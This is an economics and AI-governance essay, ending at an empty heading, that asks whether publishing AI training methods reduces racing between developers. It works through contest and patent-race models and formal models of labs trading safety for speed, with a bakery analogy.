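# Does sharing AI methods make the race to lead less intense?

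## The argument and the terms it needs

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence compete to have the most capable system, and governments increasingly see this as a competition between countries. One of several proposals for making the race less hurried is for developers to share their methods. If every developer could promptly learn how the leader built its system, leading would be worth less, and developers might spend less on getting there first.

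Openness about methods means publishing promptly how one built and trained a system: the algorithms, training recipes, code and research findings. Race effort means the money, computing power and haste that a developer or a state puts into arriving first. The argument that more of the one leads to less of the other has four steps:

1. Developers publish their methods.
2. Rivals who read them catch up sooner than they would have alone.
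3. The leader therefore ends up with less of an advantage over those rivals.
4. Each developer, seeing that first place pays less, has less reason to hurry.

Any of these steps can fail even if the others hold. A rival may fully understand a published method but lack the chips to use it, and the leader may lose its technical edge but keep its customers. Step 4 also depends on whether the future leader, whoever that is, will disclose its methods, because a developer deciding how hard to race considers what it would keep if it got in front. If only one laboratory gives its methods away, it reduces its own reward for leading but not its rivals', because a secretive rival that overtakes it can keep what it finds.

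The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) made an early version of the argument in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He reasoned that developers who expect a full share of AI's benefits whether or not they come first have less motive to put speed before safety, and can cooperate more easily. Publishing an algorithm does not by itself share those benefits, but Bostrom connected the two through lock-in, in which a habit of openness now, or a commitment that is hard to back out of, makes it more likely that much more advanced AI, or at least parts of it, will also be free to all. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives the current formal version, in which labs that immediately publish every finding cannot get ahead of one another and so slow down, though real releases fall short of that ideal.

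A firm that cannot keep the value of its ideas has less reason to pay for research, an argument Bostrom traces to Joseph Schumpeter and Kenneth Arrow. Economists of innovation usually see this loss of incentive as a problem, but people who want a less intense race hope for it. The loss would probably be partial, because some of the motives for research that Bostrom lists survive disclosure, such as staying skilled enough to use other people's discoveries and attracting researchers who want to publish and build a reputation. Copying also takes time, so a firm that shares an idea still has a period when only it can use the idea. A less intense race could still be fast, since laboratories that read each other's findings waste less work on repeating them.

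### The size of the prize and the closeness of the race

In the same paper, Bostrom also gives an argument for the opposite effect. If all developers have the same algorithms, or even the same source code, computing power and data are the main things that can still separate them. He therefore expected openness to narrow the gaps between competitors and put more of them near the front. He worried mostly that this would make it harder for a leader to slow down. Suppose that making a finished system controllable takes six more months of work. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and still be ahead, while one with rivals close behind may have to choose between doing the work and keeping its lead.

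Two bakeries racing to invent a gluten-free loaf that tastes like ordinary bread can illustrate the terms. The first to succeed will make a profit of £900 a week from it, and the other, following some months later, will make £300. The prize gap is what the leader gets minus what the rival gets, here £600 a week. The late nights, test batches and extra kitchen worker are race effort. If the only buyer were a hospital that signed a single permanent contract with the first bakery to deliver, the race would be winner-take-all, meaning that the first gets the whole prize and the other gets nothing.

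The prize gap can be small even when the prize is huge. If the loaf would earn each bakery £900 a week regardless of who invented it, both would want it badly, but neither would need to have it first. Likewise, AI's enormous value does not by itself give anyone a reason to race.

If the first baker pins the finished recipe to the shop door, the other can bake the loaf within the week, and the £600 prize shrinks. If both bakers instead pin up their notes after every failed trial, the race becomes closer. They will reach the last step at about the same time, and one more late night may settle which of them gets there first. AI developers cannot easily have one effect without the other, because they keep building new models. Publishing the method behind this year's system helps rivals compete in this year's market and also helps them build next year's system.

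Close competition drives people only to the extent that something is still at stake. Two evenly matched bakers will go to bed if the winner gets only £10 more than the loser, but they may not if the difference is £500. How steeply effort rises with this prize gap depends on how much extra effort improves the odds of winning. So the bunching that worried Bostrom does the most harm where disclosure brings competitors level but leaves most of the prize gap in place, and the least where the gap came mainly from the secret. Bostrom gave the bunching more weight. His conclusions treat the leader's lost freedom to pause as an important drawback, and he doubted that a developer could convince anyone it means to share through openness it can later reverse.

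### What a developer can be open about

Debates about "open AI" treat several kinds of openness as one. Bostrom writes that openness has many dimensions, each a matter of degree, and that even the laboratories that published most freely at the time could have been more open, for instance by letting outsiders listen to research meetings through always-on microphones.

The most common confusion is between methods and weights. Weights are the numbers in a model that are set during training. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, but they do not learn from this how to make the next one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the field, developers who release weights usually keep back the training code and the datasets; Meta's Llama models, for example, came with code for running them but not for training them.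 *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) classifies DeepSeek-R1 and the models of the French company Mistral as open-weight. It reserves "fully open source" for releases that include the training data, the training code and the documentation, such as OLMo, from the research institute Ai2.

Models of that more complete kind exist, though mostly away from the frontier. *Puro-2B* (2026), a paper about training a small language model for roughly $5,000, uses the term "open-recipe" for a release detailed enough that others can inspect and reproduce the training run. According to the paper, the leading systems are either closed or released as weights without the recipe. In the paper's own tests, some open-recipe models equal or beat several open-weight models of similar size, but these models have only two or three billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

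Releasing weights and publishing methods affect the prize gap very differently. If a developer releases a model's weights for free, a rival can use them to compete for today's customers, but the developer's knowledge of how to train the next model stays private. If the developer publishes the recipe without the weights, the rival must pay for its own training run before it has anything to sell, but it then has a method it can build on.

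Publishing methods is also a matter of degree. Krakovna (2016) points out in *Clopen AI* that a system is hard to rebuild from a research paper alone, because the results depend on the machines that run the code and on settings that take much trial and error to get right. A laboratory can therefore publish steadily and still leave its rivals with a lot of work to do to reproduce its systems.

A developer may also announce its plans or what its systems can do without revealing its methods. Krakovna calls information such as goals, forecasts and timelines strategic, as opposed to technical. Such an announcement may not help a rival build anything, but the rival can learn from it how far behind it is, and that alone can change how hard it races. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, modelled teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can skimp on safety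 to finish sooner. As Bostrom later summarised the model, more transparency about capabilities makes the race worse on average, even when it reveals nothing useful for design. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies this with models in which rivals compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but cut corners to win if they discover that they are close.

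Openness about goals is a separate kind, and Bostrom favours it almost without reservation, arguing that a developer who would gain something from a rival's success has less to race for. He recommends cross-holdings of stock and joint research ventures for the same reason. If one bakery owned 40% of another, it would lose less by coming second, even if both kept their recipes secret. These measures reduce the prize gap without disclosing any methods, so if developers who publish a lot race less intensely, that is weak evidence that publishing is the cause.

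### Which part of the gap disclosure can reach

First-mover advantage is business scholars' term for a lasting gain that comes from having been first, beyond the gain from being good. *First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988), a review that set the terms for later work, traces it to three sources. The first is technological leadership, which a pioneer gets from longer experience of making the product or from winning a race for a patent or a discovery. The second is the early capture of scarce assets, such as good sites or supplies of a material that everyone in the trade will need. The third is buyers' switching costs, meaning the money and effort customers must spend to leave the pioneer for a latecomer, for instance on retraining staff or replacing software.

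Of the sources of first-mover advantage, disclosure directly affects only technological leadership, and some of the leader's know-how already reaches followers. Lieberman and Montgomery (2012), in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, list several routes, including employees who change jobs, research papers, technical gossip and reverse engineering. Even complete disclosure of a method does not transfer a lease on a good site or a customer's settled habits. Nor does it remove network effects, which they later added as a further source of advantage, because a product that becomes more valuable as more people use it stays more valuable after everyone has learned how it works.

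This suggests a simple piece of accounting:

*prize gap = the part that rests on rivals not knowing the method + the part that rests on assets which knowing the method does not supply*

The gap under secrecy, *G*, has two parts. The asset part, *A*, is the gap that would remain if every rival knew the method from the first day. The know-how part, *K*, is the rest, so *G = K + A*. If disclosure removes a fraction *d* of the know-how part, the remaining gap is *(1 − d)K + A*. Suppose the leading bakery owns the only large oven in town and supplies a school that dislikes changing suppliers, so it would clear £200 a week more than its rival even if the recipe had been on the door from the start. Then *A* is £200, and *K* is the other £400 of the £600 gap. Publication that is late or leaves out half of what matters (*d* = 0.5) reduces the gap to £400. Full and immediate publication reduces it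 to £200, which is as low as disclosure can bring it.

In AI, the asset part may include computing power, customers, user data, a lead's tendency to grow and, for states, military and political advantage. It probably also includes skill, since a rival can read a method and still lack the people to improve on it. Lieberman and Montgomery warn that a pioneer may prosper because of the abilities that let it go first, rather than because it went first.

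The two parts of the gap are connected. Customers whom the leader wins only because it is the only one selling the loaf count towards *K*, since they would not have come if the rival had known the recipe from the first day. But once they have signed long contracts, publishing the recipe does not release them. Each month of secrecy therefore turns some of the know-how part into assets, and disclosure after a year may remove much less of the gap than disclosure on the day of launch.

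Disclosure can also make the assets worth more. Bostrom's example is a mining company that invents a way to extract hard-to-reach ore. It can let every competitor copy the technique and still profit, because it owns the ore. He expected computing power to matter relatively more in AI once everyone had the same algorithms. In such a case, *A* grows while *K* shrinks, so the total falls by less than the value of the lost secret.

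It is hard to say how large the asset part tends to be in ordinary markets. Lieberman and Montgomery cite one suggestive case, money market mutual funds, a product that almost anyone in finance can copy. Although there was little method to hide, the first fund of its kind averaged 29.2% of the market, against 19.2% for the second and 5.7% for the third.

But that gap is in market share, a measure that tends to favor pioneers. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* describes a 1997 analysis by Pieter VanderWerf and John Mahon, who found that studies using market share were far more likely to report an advantage for pioneers. When they excluded those studies and some others with questionable designs, no advantage remained. In his encyclopedia entry *First Mover Advantage* (2010), Lieberman considers the early capture of resources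 appealing in theory but seldom a large advantage in practice. Being able to name the assets therefore doesn't show that the asset part is large. General studies of market entry cannot settle whether the chips that train AI models are an exception.

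## How the size of the prize sets how hard rivals race

Economists study races like this as contests, in which rivals spend money or labour to improve their chance of a prize and don't recover what they spent, even if they win. They usually start from a model by Gordon Tullock, who was interested in firms lobbying for government favours. *The theory of contests*, a survey by Corchón, applies the same mathematics to elections, lawsuits, wars and research grants. Tullock's model can be used to calculate how much less rivals will spend when the prize for leading is smaller, and how much more they will spend when disclosure brings them closer together or draws in new competitors.

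### Effort among equal rivals

In the simplest version, each rival's chance of winning is its share of total effort. If one spends 30 and the other 20, the first has a 60% chance of winning. Doubling everyone's spending doesn't change the odds, which means much of the effort in a contest cancels out.

Most of this literature assumes that the losers get nothing, which Dickson and colleagues consider a poor fit for many real contests. A developer that comes second in AI still has something to sell. So let the winner receive *W* and each loser *L*, which makes the prize gap *G = W − L*. A rival that spends *x* and wins with probability *p* can expect

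*pW + (1 − p)L − x = L + pG − x*

The rival gets *L* whatever happens, so effort can't change it. All that effort buys is a better chance of the extra amount *G*.

A rival should keep spending until one more pound raises *pG* by exactly one pound. If the others together spend *Y*, then *p = x/(x + Y)*, and an extra pound raises *p* by *Y/(x + Y)²*. The rival therefore stops where *GY/(x + Y)² = 1*. When all *n* rivals are alike they spend the same amount, so *Y = (n − 1)x* and *x + Y = nx*. Putting these in gives

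*x = G(n − 1)/n²*

If the winner gets 100 and the loser gets nothing, the gap is 100 and two rivals spend 25 each. Neither gains by changing its spending. For example, a rival that spends 30 instead wins 54.5% of the time and nets 24.5 on average, slightly less than the 25 it nets by spending 25. If the winner still gets 100 but the loser keeps 60, the gap is 40 and each spends 10. They would also spend 10 each if the winner got 1,000 and the loser 960, because the gap would still be 40 even though the prize is ten times as large.

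The result does not depend on Tullock's formula. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) models employees competing for a promotion that goes to whoever produces more, partly through skill and partly through luck. It also finds that effort depends on the spread between the winner's and the loser's pay. Lazear and Rosen use this to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, even though the new president is no more skilled than the day before. The prospect of such a large raise kept all the vice-presidents working.

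How much luck matters is the other influence on effort. In Tullock's contest the decisiveness *r* measures this: a 1% increase in a rival's effort raises its odds of winning by *r*%. Each of *n* equal rivals then spends

*x = rG(n − 1)/n²*

With a gap of 100 and two rivals, each spends 12.5 if decisiveness is 0.5. If decisiveness is 2, each spends 50, and together they use up the whole gap. Above 2, two equal rivals can no longer settle on a steady level of spending. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game When R > 2*, showed that the rivals then choose their spending unpredictably, but on average do not together spend more than the prize is worth.

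Openness could make extra effort either more or less decisive. If everyone has the same algorithms, a lucky private discovery is less likely to change who is ahead, and extra computing power may produce a lead more reliably. But if rivals can use each other's findings immediately, extra research produces hardly any lead.

### When disclosure brings rivals level

So far the rivals have been equally good. Suppose instead that one of them knows a better method, so that each pound it spends counts *a* times as much as a pound of its rival's. Its chance of winning is *ax₁/(ax₁ + x₂)*, and the same reasoning as before, with *r* = 1, gives

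*x₁ = x₂ = Ga/(1 + a)²*

Both rivals spend the same amount. The stronger one wins more often, but when the outcome is already fairly clear, an extra pound raises either rival's chance of winning by the same small amount. With a gap of 100 and *a* = 4, the leader wins 80% of the time and each spends 16. If the leader publishes its method and *a* falls to 1, each spends 25.

Publication should also shrink the gap, but the first 36% of that reduction only cancels the effect of levelling, since a gap of 64 between equals produces the same effort (16 each) as a gap of 100 between these unequal rivals. The bigger the lead that disclosure wipes out, the more the gap has to fall:

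| Leader's advantage (*a*) | Leader's chance of winning | Effort of each rival, gap of 100 | Fall in the gap that levelling cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25 | none |
| 2 | 67% | 22 | 11% |
| 4 | 80% | 16 | 36% |
| 9 | 90% | 9 | 64% |

Economists commonly think that inequality discourages both sides, according to *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (2024). In *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking*, Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues (2013) report that this is also the usual finding for rivals who differ in how much they value the prize. But real leaders may not relax as much as the formula predicts. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* suggests that strong contestants sometimes fail to foresee that weaker ones will give up trying. A leader that keeps working at full effort against a discouraged rival has less room to speed up when the rival draws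 level, so levelling would then add less to total effort than the table implies.

### When disclosure brings in more rivals

With *r* = 1 again, *n* equal rivals spend a total of *G(n − 1)/n*. At a gap of 100, going from two rivals to four raises total spending from 50 to 75, even though each rival spends less (18.75 instead of 25). The gap would have to fall by a third to bring the total back to 50. In Gan's model of frontier laboratories, newcomers also give each existing laboratory a stronger incentive to hurry.

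Openness can draw more rivals into the race by giving laggards a better chance of winning. Corchón derives a condition for who takes part when competitors' costs differ. For two equally efficient leaders and one laggard, it implies that the laggard spends nothing if the same progress costs it at least twice as much as it costs each leader. If published methods reduce the laggard's cost to, say, one and a half times theirs, it joins the race.

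They can also attract rivals by making it less costly to lose. Lazear and Rosen found that the level of the prizes, as opposed to the spread, affects only the decision to enter, and here that decision matters a great deal. Suppose that it costs 25 to assemble a team capable of competing, that the winner gets 100 and that losers get nothing. Two rivals can just break even, and a third would lose money. Now let disclosure leave every loser with 20. The gap falls from 100 to 80, which would make two rivals spend less. But there is now room for four, because each can count on the 20, and their total effort is 60, compared with 50 before. (This assumes that customers will support three losers at 20 each, which a small market might not.)

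The example works only if a developer has to enter the race to collect the loser's share. If a developer can collect the 20 by waiting and reading the published method, a larger loser's share gives it a reason to stay out.

### What happens as the race goes on

Rivals in Tullock's contest choose their effort once. Models of patent races, in which firms compete to make a discovery and the first gets the patent, add the timing of the discovery. In Loury (1979), an early and influential model, each firm pays for research at the outset. The date of discovery is random, but a firm that pays more can expect it sooner. Each firm's chance of being first is its expected rate of discovery divided by the sum of all firms' rates, which is the same form as in Tullock's contest.

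The simple contest also leaves out the value of finishing sooner. A firm that would rather have the money this year than next will hurry even without rivals, and it will hurry more for a big prize. The claim that only the gap matters therefore applies only to the effort that comes from rivalry. Even if disclosure removed the gap completely, developers would still spend heavily on a product worth having soon.

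Firms in Loury's model cannot fall behind, because past research does not affect today's chance of success. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) studied both this kind of race and the opposite kind, where progress is certain and even the smallest head start decides the winner. Because everyone can see that the leader will stay in front, the followers give up and the leader can take its time. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, similarly found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rivals.

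Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), looked for cases in between. In one of their models, two firms need a fixed number of steps to reach a discovery. In each period, a firm can take one step, or two steps at more than twice the cost, and it learns what its rival did only afterwards. If the firms are level and not too far from the end, both take two steps. If one firm is a single step behind, it may take two steps in the hope of catching up before the leader can respond. If it is two or more steps behind, it drops out, and the leader slows to one step per period.

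A bigger prize then makes the firms compete harder only when they are close. When they are two or more steps apart, it has no effect, because the follower has already dropped out. So if one developer has practically won the race, a somewhat smaller prize would do little to reduce effort, but giving the follower the missing steps could restart the race.

In the same model, if firms can see each other's progress sooner, a follower has less chance to catch up unnoticed, and it gives up when it is only slightly behind. If they could see it immediately, any lead would be enough to end the race. Openness about progress can therefore calm a race that openness about methods would revive, at least when the firms are not exactly level.

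Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, studied a race in which both luck and strategy matter. In their model, the leader tries harder than the follower, unlike in the one-shot contest, but efforts still rise as the gap between them narrows.

*Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) comes closest in this literature to testing openness. In its model, two firms must each complete a research stage and then a development stage, and the first to finish both gets a fixed prize. When the follower completes the research stage and draws level, both firms speed up and work harder than at any other point in the race. The former leader now has more to lose, the follower has more to win, and each responds to the other's extra effort with more of its own.

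Grossman and Shapiro then let the leader license its research result to the follower for a fee. Licensing saves the follower from repeating the work, but it also takes both firms straight to the most intense phase of the race, which they might have avoided if the leader had finished first. It can also bring back a follower that would have dropped out. Licensing has these effects because it leaves the final prize unchanged.

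The effect on the first stage is less clear. If firms know the leader will license its result, they may work more or less hard to finish that stage first, depending on how they will split the gains. If the leader had to give its result away, finishing first would bring no advantage over the rival, and the first stage would probably become less urgent. Sharing only intermediate findings would then make the early part of a race less intense and the last part more intense.

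Gan's model differs because publication is full and immediate, which leaves no private last stage. A laboratory that publishes its basic research but keeps the details of its final training run secret is closer to Grossman and Shapiro's licensor.

### Research that helps competitors

In most of the models above, one firm's effort does not help the others. Openness increases what economists call spillovers, the benefits of research that go to firms that did not pay for it.

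Kenneth Arrow (1962) explained why an inventor has trouble charging for an idea. A buyer cannot judge what the idea is worth without seeing it, and has no need to pay after seeing it. Since ideas also cost little to copy, Arrow expected private firms to do less research than would be good for society. Studies cited in Gilbert's review of work on competition and innovation support him at least on the size of the spillovers, finding that society's return on research exceeds the return to the firm that paid for it.

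A small change to the contest shows how spillovers reduce effort. Suppose that each pound of a firm's research also advances its rival by as much as *s* pounds of the rival's own research would. Extra spending then helps both sides, and only the difference improves the firm's odds. With two equal rivals and *r* = 1, each spends

*x = (G/4) × (1 − s)/(1 + s)*

At a gap of 100, each rival spends 25 if there are no spillovers, about 8.3 if *s* is one half, and nothing if *s* is 1. Spillovers during the race thus reduce spending, as a fall in decisiveness would, even if the gap stays at 100.

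But progress falls by less than spending. Michael Spence (1984) pointed out that spillovers reduce both the reward for research and the amount an industry has to spend for a given improvement, because firms no longer pay separately for the same knowledge. If four firms can use each other's results in full, they need only a quarter of the total research they would need if each worked alone. In the two-firm contest with *s* at one half, each firm's spending falls by two thirds, from 25 to 8.3. Each firm also gets half the benefit of the other's 8.3, so it progresses as much as if it had spent 12.5 on its own research, which is half the original 25. Sharing therefore does more for someone who wants less money spent on racing than for someone who wants AI to arrive more slowly.

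Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal (1989) questioned whether research spending has to fall when rivals can copy the results. Even after disclosure, one reason for a firm to do research is to remain able to use other people's discoveries, which they called absorptive capacity. The more there is to learn from rivals, and the harder it is to learn, the more a firm can gain from keeping a strong research team. They showed that this motive can offset the discouragement from being copied, and sometimes outweigh it. However, firms do this research to keep up, which does not in itself require being first.

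### When openness lowers total effort

Total effort in the contest is the product of three things:

*total effort = r × G × c*

Here *c* is a measure of how close and crowded the race is. It equals *(n − 1)/n* for *n* equal rivals and *2a/(1 + a)²* for two unequal ones. Disclosure lowers total effort if the product is smaller afterwards than before. Disclosure that removes a fraction *d* of the know-how part of the gap, *K*, reduces the whole gap by *dK/G*. Writing 0 for secrecy and 1 for openness, the condition is

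*dK/G > 1 − (r₀c₀)/(r₁c₁)*

In words, the percentage fall in the gap must be larger than the fall needed to cancel any increase in closeness, crowding and decisiveness.

Suppose the gap is 100 and two thirds of it rests on know-how, as in the bakery example. Under secrecy there are two rivals, and the leader's effort counts four times as much as the other's. Total effort is then 32. Suppose also that openness attracts two more competitors and makes everyone's effort count equally, while decisiveness stays at 1. For total effort to drop below 32, the gap must fall by more than 57%. Full and immediate disclosure reduces the gap by 67%, and total effort falls to 25. Disclosure that removes only half of the know-how part reduces the gap by 33%, and total effort rises to 50.

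So partial disclosure can be worse than either secrecy or full openness. It is most likely to backfire when the winner has time to sign up customers before it publishes, but publishes early enough for everyone to start level on the next model. If no newcomers arrive, half-disclosure leaves effort almost unchanged, at 33.

In the half-open case with four equal rivals, spillovers during the race would lower total effort from 50 back to 32 if each pound a developer spent on research helped each rival as much as 12 pence of that rival's own spending. But this holds only if developers put their effort into work that others can learn from. A developer that publishes its findings still has sole use of the chips it buys. If buying more chips would get it ahead just as well as doing more research, it will buy chips, and spillovers will no longer reduce total effort.

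## Models of the AI race in which labs share their findings

Tullock's contest has a prize but leaves out danger and the length of the race. Economists who model the race to advanced AI add both. In their models, a lab that hurries is more likely to lead the market, but it also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt every lab. Gan also works out how much full and immediate publication would slow such a race.

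### What a lab gains by hurrying

Gan's model covers a period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of *N* labs chooses what share of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. A larger share brings forward *T*, the month in which the lab reaches the end of the period. It also adds danger, because safety researchers have had less time to learn when the most capable models arrive. Each lab tries to maximise

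*e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (B + pΠ)*

The first factor is the probability that no catastrophe happens. *H* is the total danger from all the labs' work over the period, and a catastrophe at one lab destroys the stakes of all of them. The second factor discounts later money at a monthly rate *r* (unrelated to the decisiveness *r* in Tullock's contest). The last factor is the lab's expected worth at the end. The lab gets *B* whether or not it wins, and with probability *p* it also gets Π, the prize for commercial leadership. Π is therefore the prize gap.

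A lab that arrives in month *T* has a chance of winning equal to *e^(−κT)* divided by the sum of the same term over all the labs, so each month of head start multiplies its odds against a given rival by *e^κ*. Here κ (kappa) is the measure of decisiveness. If κ is zero, every lab has the same chance, and if it is very large, the first to arrive is almost certain to win. Gan sets it at 0.075. A one-year head start then multiplies a lab's odds by 2.5, which gives it a 55% chance against two rivals that arrive together, instead of the 33% it would have if all three arrived together. Only differences between dates matter, so if every lab arrived a month sooner, their chances would not change.

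Now suppose the labs are level and one of them considers taking a month longer. The delay costs it *r* in discounting and *κπ(N − 1)/N* in worse odds, where π is the prize as a share of everything the labs stand to gain, or Π/(Π + NB). In return, *H* falls. Gan calls the fall that would result if every lab took the extra month "the value of a month". A lab that waits alone achieves only one *N*th of it. Multiplying both sides by *N*, the lab will wait only if the value of a month is at least

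*Nr + κ(N − 1)π*

Gan compares this hurdle with the one under a common rule, which sets a single research share for all the labs to maximise their joint payoff. Under that rule, the delay is worth accepting once the value of a month reaches *r*. The prize does not affect this hurdle, because one of the labs will win it in any case.

### The scenario in numbers

Gan's main scenario has three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month and a prize that makes up half of what the labs stand to gain. The hurdle for a racing lab is then 8.3% a month, and the contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of that. The hurdle under the common rule is 0.25% a month.

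| Scenario | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, contest half as decisive | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Three labs, no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

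Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, and chose κ so that the model would reproduce that share. The contest's large role partly follows from this choice, because discounting and indifference to other labs' losses explain a hurdle of only 0.75%, and κ has to account for the rest. These numbers are not estimates of how dangerous AI is or how fast labs will move.

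The result also depends on how dangerous the race is. Abolishing the contest would close 91% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 69% of it if that probability is 25%.

The row where the contest is half as decisive is the most useful one for partial openness. Since κ and π enter the hurdle only as a product, halving the prize's share has the same effect as halving κ. Either would slow the labs about as much as the best common rule that delays arrival by at most a year. That rule gives 30 months and 47%. But Gan does not work out how much labs would have to publish to halve either κ or the prize's share.

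### Why immediate publication slows the labs

Gan uses "open source" to mean publishing capability findings immediately and in full, not releasing weights. All labs then work from one shared frontier, which advances with the average of their research shares. A lab that does more research brings forward every lab's arrival equally, so it cannot get ahead, and its chance of winning the prize stays at one in *N*.

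Publication also changes how a lab weighs danger against speed. With separate frontiers, a lab gets the whole benefit of its own earlier arrival but counts only its own share of the harm. On a shared frontier, its extra research changes the common arrival date and the common danger by the same fraction, one *N*th of what the whole industry could do. The lab therefore weighs the two in the same proportion as a common rule would, and its hurdle falls to *r*. As a result, publication lowers the labs' research share to 0.06%, while abolishing the contest would lower it only to 0.33%.

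Publication in Gan's model reduces decisiveness and leaves the prize gap unchanged. One lab still collects Π, but chance decides which, and the labs relax because nothing they do affects who wins. The usual argument for openness, by contrast, is that it makes first place worth less.

Gan names three ways real releases fall short of the ideal. The first is delay, since a lab that publishes late has a head start for as long as the lag lasts. Even a short lag could matter in this scenario, because progress accelerates as AI does more of the research. At racing speed, half of the total gain in capability comes in about the last three of the 18 months, so labs that published everything three months late could make that half in private.

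Labs also keep some research out of the shared pool, which again gives them a private reason to speed up. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals, who can read what domestic labs publish. A foreign lab that reads everything and publishes nothing could overtake the domestic labs, which would then be in a contest again, with a rival they were helping. Sharing findings only among domestic labs would avoid this if the findings didn't leak abroad.

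### Chips, customers and disagreement about danger

With some simplifications, Gan assumes away the main objections to the argument. In the model, compute doubles every six months no matter what the labs do. Over the 69 months of the common-rule scenario it grows about 2,900-fold, while the labs use 0.06% of it for capability research. The labs do not decide how many chips to buy, so the model cannot show whether open methods would lead them to buy more.

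The labs' payoff also leaves out revenue from customers, and including it could change the result in either direction. A lab whose research helps its rivals as much as itself might prefer to use its chips to serve paying customers, which would slow research further. But a better model immediately earns more from customers, which gives labs a reason to hurry.

The labs in the model are also alike, including in how much danger they see. Suppose instead that two of three labs put the probability of catastrophe at full speed at 75%, and the third puts it at 25%. In Gan's calculations, the best common share of compute to spend on research is 0.06% if the probability is 75% and 0.72% if it is 25%. Under full openness, the labs share a frontier, so the least worried lab would set the pace. It could bring the average up to 0.72% by itself, by spending 2.2% of its own compute on research, and the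 other two could only respond by stopping their own research.

If no lab is very worried about catastrophe, publishing findings does little to slow the race. The value of a month is proportional to the probability of catastrophe. At a probability of 5%, it is 0.31% for labs that spend half their compute on research, barely above the 0.25% hurdle of a common rule. If every lab put the probability below about 4%, they would race at least as fast as in the 18-month scenario, however much they published.

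### Reducing what the loser loses

Other models reduce the prize gap directly. Armstrong and colleagues give each team a value of 1 if it builds a safe AI first, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a safe AI. The prize gap is therefore *e*, which they call enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a weak first-mover advantage as one reason a firm might prefer a rival's success to a disaster, and so have an *e* below 1.

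Each team in this model chooses how careful to be, from *s* = 0 to *s* = 1, where *s* is also the probability that the winner's AI turns out safe. Less care makes a team faster. If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each of the *n* teams chooses *s = μ/(en)*, up to a maximum of 1, where μ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. With two teams and μ at 0.5, the probability of disaster is 75% when *e* is 1, 50% when *e* is 0.5, and zero when *e* is 0.25.

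If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's care depends on its lead as well as on the prize gap. Call the lead Δ. To draw level with a leader whose care is *s*, the second team must cut its own care to *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth *s* − Δ to it, and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), since the leader succeeds with probability *s*. The two are equal when

*s = Δ/e*

At that level of care, the second team gains nothing by cutting corners to win, so the leader can be that careful, but no more careful, without risking its lead.

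Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies and discoveries as a way to reduce enmity (*e*), along with building trust and merging into joint projects. But sharing discoveries should also reduce the lead (Δ). If the lead is 0.3 and *e* is 0.6, the leader's care is 0.5. If publication then reduces the lead to 0.1 and *e* to 0.3, the leader's care falls to 0.33, even though a rival's win is only half as bad as before. Publication makes the leader more careful only if it reduces *e* by a larger percentage than it reduces the lead.

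That may be hard to achieve. In slides for a talk, *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem* (2017), Bostrom guessed that the leader would be a couple of years ahead if developers shared little and a few months ahead if they shared a lot. If Δ shrinks in the same proportion, *e* would have to fall by roughly 80 to 90% just to keep the leader as careful as before.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies the last decision in the race, when either of two players could deploy a very powerful AI that may not be safe. If it is safe, the first to deploy gets a share 1 − *S* of its value and the other gets *S*. If it isn't, both suffer the same loss. Each player compares deploying first with letting the other do so, and because the disaster would hurt it equally in both cases, the size of the disaster cancels out. A player therefore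 deploys as soon as the value of the AI exceeds

*I/((1 − 2S)a)*

where *I* is the cost of deploying and *a* is the probability that the AI is safe. The quantity 1 − 2*S* is the prize gap as a share of the whole prize. Suppose that deploying costs 10 and the AI has a 50% chance of being safe. If the loser gets nothing, the players deploy once the AI is worth 20. If the loser gets a quarter, they wait until it is worth 40, and at 40% they wait until it is worth 100. At an equal split, neither has any reason to go first.

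Tan also calculates how large the loser's share of the gains must be for the players to wait as long as someone who counted both sides' losses would want. In the same example, if each player would lose 100 in a disaster, the loser needs about 45%. The worse the disaster, the closer the required share is to half, so a modest share would be far too small.

The cancellation happens only if the rival is about to deploy anyway. If a lab's holding back might mean that nobody deploys, a bigger potential disaster would give it a reason to hold back. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down makes everyone somewhat safer, so fear of catastrophe still restrains it a little.

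Tan raises *S* through a windfall clause, an agreement to redistribute part of the profits from advanced AI. Publishing the method could also raise *S*, but only if the loser still has time to use it. Tan doubts that it would. In the paper, whoever first has AI that outperforms people at everything comes to dominate its rival militarily and economically, so *S* is close to zero without an agreement. Gan's losers, by contrast, keep *B*. On Tan's assumption, a method published at the moment of deployment comes too late to matter, while one published months earlier might have enabled both players to deploy.

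### How many labs race, and which of them publish

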